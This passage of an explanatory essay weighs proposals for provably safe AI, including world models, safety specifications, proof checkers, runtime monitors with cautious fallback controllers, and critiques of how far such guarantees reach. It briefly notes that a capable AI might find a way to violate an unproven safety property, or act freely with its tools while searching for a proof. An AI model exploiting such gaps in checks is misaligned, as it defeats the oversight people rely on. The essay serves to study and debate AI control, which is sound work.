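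Changing the specification gives people the most exact control over what a result means, but it doesn't let them control whether the system finds one. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 statements listed as open problems, and it settled eight. A checker limits what counts as a proof, but not what an agent does with its tools while searching for one.

### Proposals for AI with proven guarantees

Some researchers want to control advanced AI much as a shield controls the water tank. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a design with three components. A world model predicts how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the model, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it won't. In the tank example, the world model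 is the flow limits, the specification is the formulas, and the verifier is the software that solves the game.

The proposal grades world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. One system can mix grades, with a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues also require a specification that the system can satisfy completely, such as "the tank never overflows", because a reward without an upper limit always gives a system a reason to push further.

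Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had already proposed building such checks into hardware. Chips would run code only with a proof that it meets their requirements, and DNA synthesisers and drones would also need a proof before they operated. An AI could write the code and the proof but not the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines of Python. They expect neural networks to be too messy to verify, so they would use networks to discover methods and then deploy ordinary code that does the same job. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small example in which software extracted an addition method from a trained network as Python code and proved that the code works for all numbers.

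Tegmark and Omohundro call proof the only path to controllable AI. They argue that a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable AI may find. This argument is reasonable for a fully described computer, where a proof could in principle go through every state. It is much weaker for a computer connected to a city or a laboratory, where a proof may be missing because the description of the surroundings is incomplete. Any proof that does exist also depends on the accuracy of that description.

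### The missing description of the world

The main objection to the proposals is that a hospital or a street doesn't come with exact rules, as chess and formal mathematics do. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson gives the example of the software that helped land a rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that the program was free of certain internal errors, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so such a proof doesn't address the other 80%.

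Dickson's harder case is a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless. He argues that an exact prediction would require simulating a virus inside a human body for years. In 2022, a leading project simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals call for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physics changes. Dalrymple and colleagues have a good answer, which is that present theories are accurate within known conditions and the specification can require the system to stay within them.

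The post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers the larger objection by arguing that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can put an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature, as the tank model bounds the inflow without predicting it. A monitor can compare the model with what happens and switch to a cautious backup controller if they differ. The guarantee depends on the model being right, and the monitor tests that condition, which answers a commenter's objection on the same post that monitoring would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". A monitor would have been useful in the tank, where the shield stops blocking actions once the model fails.

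Guarantees can also cover a short period, after which the system needs a new one. Dalrymple and colleagues show why this helps. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe within the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The harder problem is justifying the value of ε, which the proof can't do.

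Supporters also answer by proposing narrower guarantees. A commenter on Dickson's essay pointed out that a DNA synthesiser could provably refuse to make certain known pathogens without anyone simulating a body. This is feasible because the forbidden sequences can be listed exactly, but it wouldn't stop a new pathogen that isn't on the list.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This doesn't follow, because a guarantee has to cover every plan, whereas an attacker needs only one that works. They are more convincing when they say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit.

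People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a set of possible human behaviours instead of predicting one. A critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, asked how anyone would do this for human psychology. If the set includes everything a person might do after reading a message, almost no message is provably harmless, and a chatbot would be in the same position as the tank with an inflow of 33 litres a second. Using a smaller set means justifying why the other behaviours were left out.

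By October 2026, proof search was the component that had clearly advanced. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro cited a system that had proved 82.6% of the theorems in one formal library as a sign of what was coming. Moalla and colleagues report that h1, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, proved 670 of the 672 university competition problems in a standard test. These provers start from a statement that someone has already made exact, so their success does little to answer Dickson's objection about models of the world.

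Critics and supporters agree most about software, which, like a board game, has an exact description. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work, and Tegmark and Omohundro list secure computers among their first goals. Tegmark and Omohundro note that it is easy to write a formal requirement that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but an intruder who steals a valid password satisfies that requirement.
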